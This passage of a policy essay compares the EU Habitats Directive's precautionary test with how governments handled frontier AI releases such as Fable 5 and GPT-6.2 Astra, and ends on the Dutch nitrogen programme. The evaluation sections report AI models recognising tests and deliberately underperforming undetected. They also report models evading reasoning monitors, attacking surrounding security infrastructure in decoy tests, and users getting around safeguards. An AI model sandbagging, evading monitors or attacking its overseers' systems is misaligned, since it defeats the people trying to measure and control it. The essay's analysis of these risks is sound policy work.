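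On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners. Three days later it received a letter from the Commerce Department. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that the letter ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models worldwide.

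The government did not publish the legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks it most likely relied on export-control regulations, which let the department impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but the government had never enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The law was unclear because a user abroad sends requests to Anthropic's servers and never receives the model's weights. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign customers' use of American online software, and in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend them to remote access.

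On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for some American organisations. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, having told the government which partners were taking part. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch and changed it at the government's request. On 8 July, 12 days later, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

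The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic was more specific. It promised government evaluators early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work on a voluntary industry-wide standard.

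The White House finished the voluntary framework by its deadline of 1 August. An official confirmed this two days later but gave no details (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. Some details came out after a meeting with large technology companies, including a plan to exempt lower-cost "open" models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*). On 13 October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed among the unknowns which models it covered and who had access to it.

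### The dispute over Fable 5

The directive came after Amazon researchers reported finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it had little obvious reason to exaggerate the problem.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, gave the fullest public account of the government's position. In Rozenshtein's summary, Sacks described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration had asked Anthropic to repair the fault or withdraw the model, and used export controls as a last resort when the company refused. The Next Web, citing anonymous sources, mentions another possible concern, that a group linked to China might gain access to Mythos through the flaw.

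Anthropic answered that the software vulnerabilities the model had found were minor and that the government had known of them before the release. It then tested other models on the same material and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tested could produce it, even the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

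Each side had some outside support. Researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Rozenshtein, writing while the controls were in force, found the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank and severe critic of the administration, accepted that the action may have been legitimate.

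If Anthropic's results are right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to hinder attackers, who could have used another model for the same work. That answers this particular report well, but it relies on the kind of moving baseline that the 180 limestone roads illustrated. It also leaves open whether some other technique could reach the abilities that only Mythos 5 has. Anthropic wrote that nobody had yet found a technique that unlocked a wide range of harmful behaviour, but also that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust. Under the no-adverse-effect test, the second statement would count against the company, because an authority could hardly call a doubt unreasonable when the developer shares it.

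Anthropic disputed the danger but trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding work more often. A 99% block rate is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99^100). Anthropic says that whatever gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker, so an assessor would need to test that claim as well as the block rate.

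### Comparison with Article 6(3)

The US government acted on GPT-5.6 before its general launch, as an authority does under Article 6(3). Its directive on Fable 5 came three days after the model went on sale, so it was closer to the continuing duty in Article 6(2) to prevent harm from activities already under way. The table still compares both decisions with Article 6(3), because in both cases officials decided whether the public could have the model.

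| Feature | Article 6(3) | Fable 5 directive | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published test | Yes, in the Directive and the Court's rulings | None | None |
| Stated object | The site's conservation objectives | National security, with no public definition | None made public |
| Reasons | An assessment with complete, precise and definitive findings | No official statement of the evidence | None beyond the fact of the request |
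| Who bears doubt | The proponent | Anthropic, in practice | OpenAI, in practice |
| Time limits | None in the Directive | Immediate effect, lifted after 18 days | None announced, cleared after 12 days |
| Public consultation | The public concerned has a right to take part | None | None |
| Access to a court | Environmental groups can challenge a consent | The two sides negotiated instead | No formal order to challenge |

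All three procedures made the proponent wait while the authority had doubts, but in the two American cases nobody else could check whether those doubts were reasonable. Peter Sweetman could challenge the Galway bypass because the planning board had published its findings and the Directive contained a test to judge them by. Nobody could show in the same way that the Commerce Department was wrong to stop Fable 5 or that the administration was wrong to clear GPT-5.6, though wrongly clearing a model matters just as much to the public as wrongly stopping one.

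The government also did not treat similar models alike. Rozenshtein notes that it reportedly had no plans to control other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Under Article 6(3), if several projects have the same effect, that is a reason to assess them together, not to stop only one.

The Center for American Progress calls the result a licensing system that is "voluntary" in name only, and says the directive starkly contradicts the order signed ten days earlier. Read literally, the two are consistent, since the order's disclaimer covers only its own section on frontier models and does not affect export-control law. The think tank's claim that the system is voluntary in name only is stronger. OpenAI presented its limited preview as part of its normal engagement with the government, and nothing public shows that it feared a directive of its own. But it had just seen a competitor lose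 its best model for two weeks, which would make any company reluctant to refuse a request.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would replace such improvised letters with a legal procedure. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The House referred it to two committees. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September.

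Under the bill, a developer can release a new frontier model without anyone's approval, provided it publishes a report on the model before or at release. The main check applies to the company as a whole. Under the text from the US House of Representatives, the largest developers must hire an "independent verification organization", an outside assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. These are developers that, over the previous three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

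The assessor may see unredacted records and question staff. At least every six months, it reports on whether the developer's safeguards and procedures are adequate. The bill defines adequate as meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations, and the assessor then has seven days to judge that response. If new information invalidates an earlier favourable finding, the assessor must report this within a week.

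Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that assessors will compete for customers on quality. That is plausible, but the customers are developers, who may prefer an assessor that finds little wrong. A similar conflict of interest arises when British applicants write their own "shadow" assessments under the Habitats rules. To address this, the bill requires the Commerce Department to revoke an assessor's licence if models it verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor had identified the problem and the developer failed to fix it. People harmed by a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for wilful misconduct, not for carelessness.

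An assessor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use, in two stages.

1. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination that the risk exists. The developer normally gets a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close. The order lapses after 45 days at the latest.
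2. A final order needs a written finding with the facts behind it. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.

The Secretary must lift either kind of order once the risk has passed. A developer can ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order, and the Secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must demonstrate "that adequate evidence supports the order". The bill differs from Article 6(3) in placing this burden of justification on the Secretary.

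This protection is weaker than it first appears. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, decides whether the Secretary's own evidence is adequate. Until there is a final order, courts can review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. An order of that length under the bill would have ended before a court could review it on any other grounds, and possibly before the hearing.

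The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not have prevented the June directive, because the government could have argued that it was acting on a different ground, to keep sensitive technology from foreigners.

### Two different defaults

Suppose two competent assessors study the same model and disagree about whether it would let an amateur shut down a power grid. Under Article 6(3) the authority must refuse consent because a reasonable doubt remains, whereas the FRONTIER Act allows the developer to release the model unless the Secretary intervenes.

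Under Article 6(3), a project needs the authority's consent, so it waits if the authority takes no decision. A provisional order, by contrast, expires if the Secretary takes no further decision, and the developer can then go ahead.

Under the bill, the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence" of a foreseeable and material risk that is present or impending, not proof that a catastrophe will happen. The first assessor's study might supply that evidence. So although the government bears the burden of proof, the standard it must meet may be fairly low.

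### The case for making the government justify a restriction

The main argument is that a government could use the power to refuse models to punish some companies and reward others. The Center for American Progress gives hypothetical examples. An administration could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. It could block one company's release and clear that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It could secretly demand changes to a model's political content as a condition of release.

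The administration's history with Anthropic gives the worry some basis. Earlier in 2026 the government had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", a step Rozenshtein considers legally dubious and Anthropic was fighting in court. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. None of this proves retaliation, and the department lifted the controls within three weeks, after a repair and a set of commitments that had some connection with security. But without published reasons, Anthropic's competitors and customers cannot tell whether politics played a part.

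A strict standard could make such abuse easier, because scientists in this field agree on so little that an official who wants to refuse a model will nearly always find a qualified person to raise a doubt. A refusal without a good reason is harder to defend if the official must instead produce evidence of a specific and imminent danger.

Licensing can also protect established companies from new ones. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House previewed its framework only with selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the document. Smaller developers would be at a disadvantage under a public test too, but secrecy makes it worse. Anthropic had enough staff to train a new classifier while negotiating in Washington, and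 enough income to survive without its flagship model. A start-up with one product might have closed. The bill limits this problem by requiring full outside assessment only of the largest developers.

### The case against it

The developer usually knows far more about its model than the government does, and a rule like Article 6(3) would give the developer a reason to hand over the evidence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to find the danger first. The assessors' access to company records would help, but Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that "oversight begins too late" without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Delay matters most once a developer has published a model's weights, because an order could not retrieve them.

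Some dangerous models might also fall outside the bill. King, who supports it, points out that a research company could spend well over $10 billion and avoid full assessment because it had no revenue yet. The bill also lets officials raise its threshold of 10^26 training operations but not lower it, so a capable model trained more efficiently could be exempt altogether.

The bill would leave the states less able to step in if the federal government failed to act. It would stop them from imposing their own duties on developers for transparency, audits and incident reports about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act among the laws this clause targets.

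Political favour can also mean leniency. The bill lets a developer contest an order but gives outsiders no way to demand one, so a Secretary who ignored a warning about a friendly company's model would face little beyond questions from Congress. The Habitats Directive deals with this better. Many of its leading cases began when a conservation group or campaigner challenged an approval that the authorities had wanted to give.

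The abuse-of-power objection is convincing against what happened in June 2026, but less so against licensing in general. Most of the abuses the Center for American Progress describes depend on secret criteria, unexplained decisions and a lack of court review. A licensing law could remedy all three and still leave the burden of proof with the developer, as Article 6(3) does. Some people who worry about abuse still want the government to be able to block models. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed letting the government block a model that outside assessors had found unacceptably risky, with protection against "political favoritism". The Center for American Progress suggests a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and judicial review.

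Delay is the harder problem for an AI version of Article 6(3), and slow court cases like the one over Doel are only part of it. An official could keep a model off the market until it was obsolete by asking for further studies, without refusing approval. A licensing law would therefore need to require the authority to decide within weeks and give both the developer and the public a fast appeal. The legislature would also have to decide what happens if the authority misses the deadline. If the developer may then release the model, an overworked authority could let a dangerous one through. If the developer must keep waiting, officials could still block the release by doing nothing until a court ordered them to decide.

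## GPT-6.2 Astra: one release under the EU's AI rules and under the Habitats test

The US government never published its evidence about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6, so outsiders cannot tell how either model would have fared under another rule. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is better documented. OpenAI published a long safety report when it released the model on 17 November 2026, and a British government institute has since published a test of the model's hacking ability. The release came about fifteen weeks after the EU gained the power to enforce its rules for such models. Those rules are existing law, but how Article 6(3) would treat the same release can only be inferred.

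### A release with a "Critical" rating

GPT-6.2 Astra was on general sale, unlike Mythos 5. Subscribers to ChatGPT Work and the coding tool Codex could use it from the first day, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026). Developers could build it into their own products for $8 per million tokens (fragments of text) sent to the model and $40 per million it produced.

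OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) the same day. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a critical commentary, quotes the card's main conclusions. OpenAI determined that the model met its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity and the lower "High" threshold for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. It was the first model OpenAI released that reached "High" for self-improvement.

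OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September about the predecessor GPT-6 Astra, explains what "Critical" means. A model meets the threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also meets the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

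OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then concluded that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm". At launch, OpenAI blocked the model from creating exploits but allowed defensive tasks such as checking code for flaws, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet to GPT-6.2.

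### Twelve break-ins out of twelve

The AI Security Institute published its results on 1 December in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which testers can stage attacks. In *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) reports that the institute spent five months building it with a security firm, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The institute had planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but it did not plant one in Zero Energy.

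GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. In April, the best result on an easier range was still Claude Mythos Preview's 3 successes in 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute.

The institute tested a pre-release version between 10 and 13 November with its cyber safeguards switched off, so the results do not show how often the public version would refuse to help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists two further limits: no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The lack of defenders probably matters more, since even the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, during which an alert team might have noticed something.

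Within those limits, the finding is strong. If the model's true success rate on this network were below 78%, the chance of 12 successes in a row would be about 5% or less. A dozen runs can therefore be enough to show that a model has a dangerous ability, while thousands of runs without a success may not rule one out.

### Screening the model

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, has special rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". These are broadly the most capable models, and the law presumes that a model is one of them if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model qualifies. The developer must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

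A 2025 Code of Practice sets out the Act's requirements in more detail. Signing it is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way to show compliance, and OpenAI has signed. The Code's safety and security chapter requires developers to examine four risks every time: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over the model, and harmful manipulation of people. They must also look for other risks.

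Screening under Article 6(3) would reach the same result in a different way. The authority would order a full assessment unless it could exclude a significant effect, and after the Irish mussel ruling it would have to ignore the safeguards when deciding. The British test, which was run with the safeguards off, comes close to the evidence the authority would need. Running it that way limits what the result shows about the product on sale, but is correct for screening.

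OpenAI has applied a similar threshold to itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company "cannot rule out" critical capabilities in the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI treated the model as potentially critical without waiting for proof. Under the cockle judgment, doubt has the same effect at screening, but a public authority has to act on it.

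### Who sets the acceptable level of risk

Under the Code, the developer writes its own acceptance criteria. It sorts models into tiers, usually by capability, adds a safety margin, and may go ahead only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the margin should allow for models that improve after the assessment, tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, and safeguards that people bypass. They found that developers often leave the margin out.

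They also compare these tiers with the limits in older industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours, and a regulator sets that figure, not the airlines or manufacturers. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. "Critical", by contrast, describes what GPT-6.2 Astra can do, not how likely it is that somebody will use the model to shut down a hospital. A promise to "sufficiently minimize" the risk also doesn't specify how much risk may remain.

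Article 6(3) would require a statement of what is to be protected before anyone assessed the model. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole", which is too broad for any developer to prove that a model would cause no harm. The Code's four risks are narrower, but they are headings for an assessment and do not describe a condition to be maintained.

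An objective suggested earlier for critical infrastructure would be specific enough: no model on general sale can get into a listed operator's control systems without expert help. The rest of this comparison uses that objective. One about fraud or biological weapons might give a different result.

### Findings without gaps

The Code requires evaluations that reflect the state of the art, in most cases with independent outside evaluators. The developer can express its conclusions in several ways, and according to Ziosi and colleagues, the Code's examples include a probability range and a label such as "moderate". An appropriate assessment could use such estimates, but it would have to end in a definite finding about the control systems, so a "moderate" risk of a break-in would mean refusal.

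Whether any assessment could reach a definite and favourable finding depends on what tests can now establish, and developers and evaluators keep running out of hard tests. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. A perfect score gives only a lower limit on what a model can do, and the same limitation now applies to Zero Energy. The institute's chief executive wrote that it had expected the range to remain difficult for much longer.

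In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR found that the length of the tasks models can complete, mostly in software, doubles about every 3.6 months. METR did not test whether cyber skills grow at the same pace. If they do, models could handle cyber tasks about 2.6 times as long by the end of the five months it took to build Zero Energy.

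Some tests still include challenges that the model cannot solve. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation on real software and hardware, the model solved 63% of the easy challenges and none in the "Elite" class. But it solved more of the hard challenges (39%) than the medium ones (30%), and GPT-5.6 Sol showed the same pattern. The labels evidently do not match how difficult the challenges are for models, so a regulator could not assume that a model that fails in the top class is safely below a given level of capability.

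Another problem with testing a model's behaviour is that the model may recognise the tests. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and Mowshowitz argues that even the earlier model often recognised tests when its written reasoning didn't show it.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *f* of real tasks, but recognises a share *r* of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will see misbehaviour in only (1 − *r*) × *f* of their trials. After *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on *f* is about 3/(*n* × (1 − *r*)), instead of 3/*n*. With 3,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.1% if the model never recognises a test, 1% if it recognises nine in ten, and 10% if it recognises 99 in 100. If it recognises all of them, testers learn nothing from the trials about its behaviour elsewhere.

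After AI agents taking a cyber test broke into another organisation's systems, OpenAI built decoy tests to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra in none. The difference could be due to better training or to Astra being better at recognising decoys.

A second result supports the first explanation. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks, which should be harder for a model to recognise as a test. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in it as Sol did. The improvement is therefore probably real, but it may be smaller than the fall from 56% to zero suggests.

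The same overview reports that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without OpenAI's monitors detecting it. It did this when testers told it to, and OpenAI has not reported it doing so unprompted. Still, an evaluator who gets a low score can no longer be sure that it reflects the model's ability.

Ziosi and colleagues argue more generally that safety cases "cannot rule out unknown risks" and may therefore create false confidence. Under the cockle judgment, unknown risks alone would not defeat an application. But several of the doubts about GPT-6.2 Astra are known and are based on OpenAI's own tests.

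### Safeguards on the day of release

The Code requires safeguards that keep the risk acceptable even when people try to get around them. Under Article 6(3), each safeguard would also have to be proven by the day of consent.

OpenAI trains the model to refuse harmful requests, uses classifiers to check for misuse, and has staff investigate suspicious accounts afterwards. The best public figure is for the first of these layers. On a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For only one attempt in a million to succeed, the other layers would have to stop all but about one in 85,000 of the requests that the model does not refuse. The requirement could be lower, because an answer that gets through may be useless to the attacker, but an assessor would need evidence of that.

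The figure is also for the earlier model. OpenAI noticed that GPT-6.2 had become easier to trick in some respects and adjusted which high-risk requests the model refuses. Mowshowitz credits the company with reporting this plainly and considers the problem partly solved. An authority that treated each version as a new project would need the new version's results, including those from after the adjustment. It would have little reason to assume they matched the old ones, since OpenAI itself had found that the new version was worse in some respects.

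Experience with other models suggests that determined people find ways around safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven developers, including OpenAI.

Monitoring could count as mitigation here if it stopped attacks early enough. Even the fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, which could leave time to intervene. OpenAI checks GPT-6 Astra's reasoning and actions and automatically stops work that looks unauthorised. But in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitoring of its reasoning. An attacker could also split the work among several accounts so that none ran long enough to look suspicious.

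Leaving out the dangerous ability would be more promising. Safety engineers prefer a product that is safe by design to one that depends on guards, because guards can fail. Ziosi and colleagues report early evidence that filtering the training data may produce models that robustly lack knowledge of some complex scientific subjects. A developer could then argue as the biologist did about the clams that live below the reach of the dredge. But this would be harder for hacking than for biology, because finding flaws in programs draws on the same skills as writing programs, which is what customers buy Astra to do.

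### A report to the AI Office or a decision by it

The EU procedure ends with a model report, which the developer must give the Commission's AI Office by the time of release. The report must justify the release in detail, including the safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. If the developer submits an interim report and the Office accepts that it is acting in good faith, the developer can deliver the full report up to 15 business days after release. For GPT-6.2 Astra, that deadline would have been 8 December, three weeks after customers got the model.

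A release does not need the Office's approval, so it goes ahead if the Office does nothing. The developer's counterpart in the Habitats cases is Coillte, the Irish forestry company that screened its own cable.

However, the Office has had substantial powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through appointed experts, and require the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". It can also require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An independent scientific panel can alert the Office to a dangerous model. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the AI Act mainly concerned separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and would not have introduced approval before release.

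This arrangement is better than the letters and requests that Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with in Washington, because a published law defines the powers and the EU's courts can review how the Commission uses them. It also lets the Office respond to evidence that arrives after launch. The British results appeared two weeks later, and the Office could cite them in a request for OpenAI's own data.

But late evidence is also the main weakness. An authority applying Article 6(3) would have needed those results, and a test with the safeguards on, before 17 November. The public would have had a chance to comment, and an association of hospitals or water companies could have challenged a consent in court. Under the AI Act, there is no consent to challenge. Companies that build on a model can complain to the Office about its developer, but the Act gives the people at risk from the model no equivalent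 right. The full model report is also confidential, so they could not easily find its gaps.

### Which uses could pass

The no-adverse-effect test applies to a project, and a developer can define the project narrowly. The results below come from applying the infrastructure objective to the public evidence about GPT-6.2 Astra.

| Use | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed program that summarises hospital letters, with no free requests and no ability to run code | Could pass | The model has no means of reaching a control system |
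| A power company's engineers test a copy of their own system, cut off from every other network | Could pass | An inspector can check the isolation |
| General sale with tools, as on 17 November | Could not pass | The model has the ability, and its safeguards have known weaknesses |
| Advanced hacking functions for vetted defenders | Turns on missing evidence | How well vetting keeps out impostors and thieves |
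| General sale with monitoring that stops long attacks | Turns on missing evidence | How quickly and reliably it detects attacks, including divided ones |

For the second use, OpenAI would have to install Astra on the company's premises or provide a dedicated connection, because customers normally reach it over the internet. The engineers would also need to keep any flaws they found secret until the manufacturer had fixed them, because other operators may use the same equipment.

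OpenAI may have better evidence than it has published, and some of it could settle the last two rows. If tests had shown, for instance, that its monitors stopped each of 500 realistic attacks within an hour, across different attackers and methods, the case for general sale would be much stronger. Even then, the 95% upper bound on the monitors' failure rate would be about 0.6%, and the authority would have to decide whether a competent scientist could still reasonably doubt that listed operators were safe. On the strict reading of the cockle judgment, a possible failure rate of 0.6% is probably too high.

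The exception in Article 6(4) would probably not allow the general release either, because an alternative for defensive work was available before GPT-6.2 Astra went on sale. On 5 November OpenAI introduced a model for finding and repairing flaws, which it offers to trusted defenders, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*.

### The cost of refusing

Refusing the general release would have denied users benefits mostly unrelated to hacking, and Article 6(3) would not let the authority consider that loss. Rojas reports, from OpenAI's figures, that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost.

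A consistent authority would also have refused GPT-6 Astra, which has the same "Critical" rating and also broke into Zero Energy. Customers would have been left with something like GPT-5.6 Sol, two steps back instead of one. If the next models are even better at hacking, each refusal would widen the gap between the best model in the laboratory and the best one on sale.

The loss to defenders is harder to judge. *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that the British government has been trying out frontier models for its own cyber defence. Large organisations like it could pass a vetting procedure, but a dental practice or a small town's waterworks probably could not, or would never apply. These smaller organisations benefit when the makers of their software use the models, but nobody checks how they have set up their own networks. The National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy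 results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, which many would find easier with a capable model.

The argument about open models can support either side. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in cyber tests by 6 to 10 months. The AI Security Institute later found a narrower gap, but warned that this did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability.

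If an open model reaches Astra's level six months after Astra, refusing Astra would protect the listed operators for at most six months, unless they use the time to repair their systems. Meanwhile, some customers would move to open models, where no company can block a request or suspend an account. At first this would add little danger, because those models would be weaker than Astra. The danger would grow once the open models had caught up and many people were used to running them.

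The AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk, so the Act applies when a developer offers one in the EU. But a criminal can download the weights from a server outside the EU. The authority could still refuse Astra on the ground that six months of protection is worth having, if operators had a plan for using that time.

A refusal by the EU alone would achieve less than that if OpenAI still sold GPT-6.2 Astra in the United States, because a criminal with an American account could use the model to attack a hospital in Galway.

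## The Dutch nitrogen programme and its annulment, 2015 to 2019

At Lough Corrib, the planning board could identify exactly what one road would destroy. Nature sites can also be damaged by thousands of projects that each add too little pollution to notice. Article 6(3) requires authorities to count these in-combination effects, but it doesn't explain how an official deciding one farm's application should account for all the others.

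From July 2015 the Netherlands tried to solve this problem with a single national assessment, the Programma Aanpak Stikstof (PAS), or nitrogen programme. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice set conditions that the PAS could hardly meet, and in May 2019 the Dutch Council of State (Raad van State) ruled that authorities could not base permits on it.

### Nitrogen above the critical load

Nitrogen damages nature in the form of nitrogen oxides, which come mostly from combustion, and ammonia, which comes mostly from farming. The nitrogen gas that makes up most of the air does not itself do this damage. Loyens & Loeff's *Exploring solutions for the Dutch nitrogen impasse* (2025), a white paper by lawyers, engineers and ecologists, explains that both pollutants spread through the air and settle on the land, a process called nitrogen deposition. This enriches and acidifies the soil, which changes the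 vegetation, especially in habitats with poor soil such as heaths and bogs.

Scientists have set a critical load for each protected habitat type, which is the yearly nitrogen deposition above which damage cannot be ruled out. Dutch officials express it in mol of nitrogen per hectare. A mol is a fixed number of particles. Kilograms of pollutant would be misleading, because a kilogram of ammonia contains about 820 grams of nitrogen and a kilogram of nitrogen dioxide only about 300. One mol of nitrogen weighs 14 grams, whichever compound it comes from.

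Deposition above the critical load indicates a risk of damage but does not prove it, because water levels and site management also affect a habitat's condition. In its ruling of 29 May 2019, the Raad van State treated the size and duration of the excess as important indicators but rejected the argument that the critical load was an absolute limit.

Livestock farming is the largest domestic source of nitrogen deposition in the Netherlands. About 34% of the deposition comes from neighbouring countries, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Habitats Directive as a Tool for Systemic Biodiversity Litigation* (2025), although the Netherlands sends about four times as much nitrogen abroad as it receives.

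An invented example shows how small contributions add up. A heath has a critical load of 1,071 mol of nitrogen (about 15 kilograms) per hectare a year but already receives 1,500 mol, which is 40% too much. Then 5,000 projects, such as barns, houses and roads, each add 0.04 mol, or about half a gram per hectare a year. No ecologist could detect the effect of a single project on the heather, but together the projects raise the deposition by 200 mol, to 1,700.

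An authority that considered each project only by itself would approve all 5,000, because none would do noticeable harm alone. Refusing them all because the heath was already overloaded would stop a great deal of building, and each refusal would keep only half a gram of nitrogen per hectare off the heath. The Dutch government designed the PAS to avoid both outcomes.

### How the programme created room for new emissions

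The PAS covered 118 Natura 2000 sites. The government wanted to preserve and eventually restore their nitrogen-sensitive habitats while making room for new economic activity. For the first six years it aimed mainly to stop the habitats from getting worse, and many improvements could wait for a second or third period.

Officials made one appropriate assessment for the whole programme, with a separate analysis of each site. They started from the deposition in 2014 and forecast how it would develop. The forecast included three kinds of improvement:

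- Source measures would reduce ammonia from farms through cleaner barns, better ways of spreading manure, and changes to feed and farm management.
- Restoration measures, such as raising the water level in bogs and removing young birch trees, would make habitats more resilient.
- Emissions would also fall for reasons unrelated to the programme, for instance because cars were becoming cleaner.

The government then made part of the expected reduction available for new emissions. Farming, for example, was allowed to use half of the reduction expected from the source measures. Authorities used software called AERIUS to calculate how much nitrogen a project would deposit on each hectare and to track how much of the allowance they had allocated. Projects that fitted within the available allowance did not need a separate nitrogen assessment.

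The procedure depended on how much nitrogen a project would deposit on a site:

- Up to 0.05 mol per hectare a year, the proponent did not have to do anything.
- Between 0.05 and 1 mol, the proponent needed no permit but in certain cases had to notify the authorities.
- Above 1 mol, the proponent needed a permit. If the project increased deposition, the authority also had to allot it some of the room.

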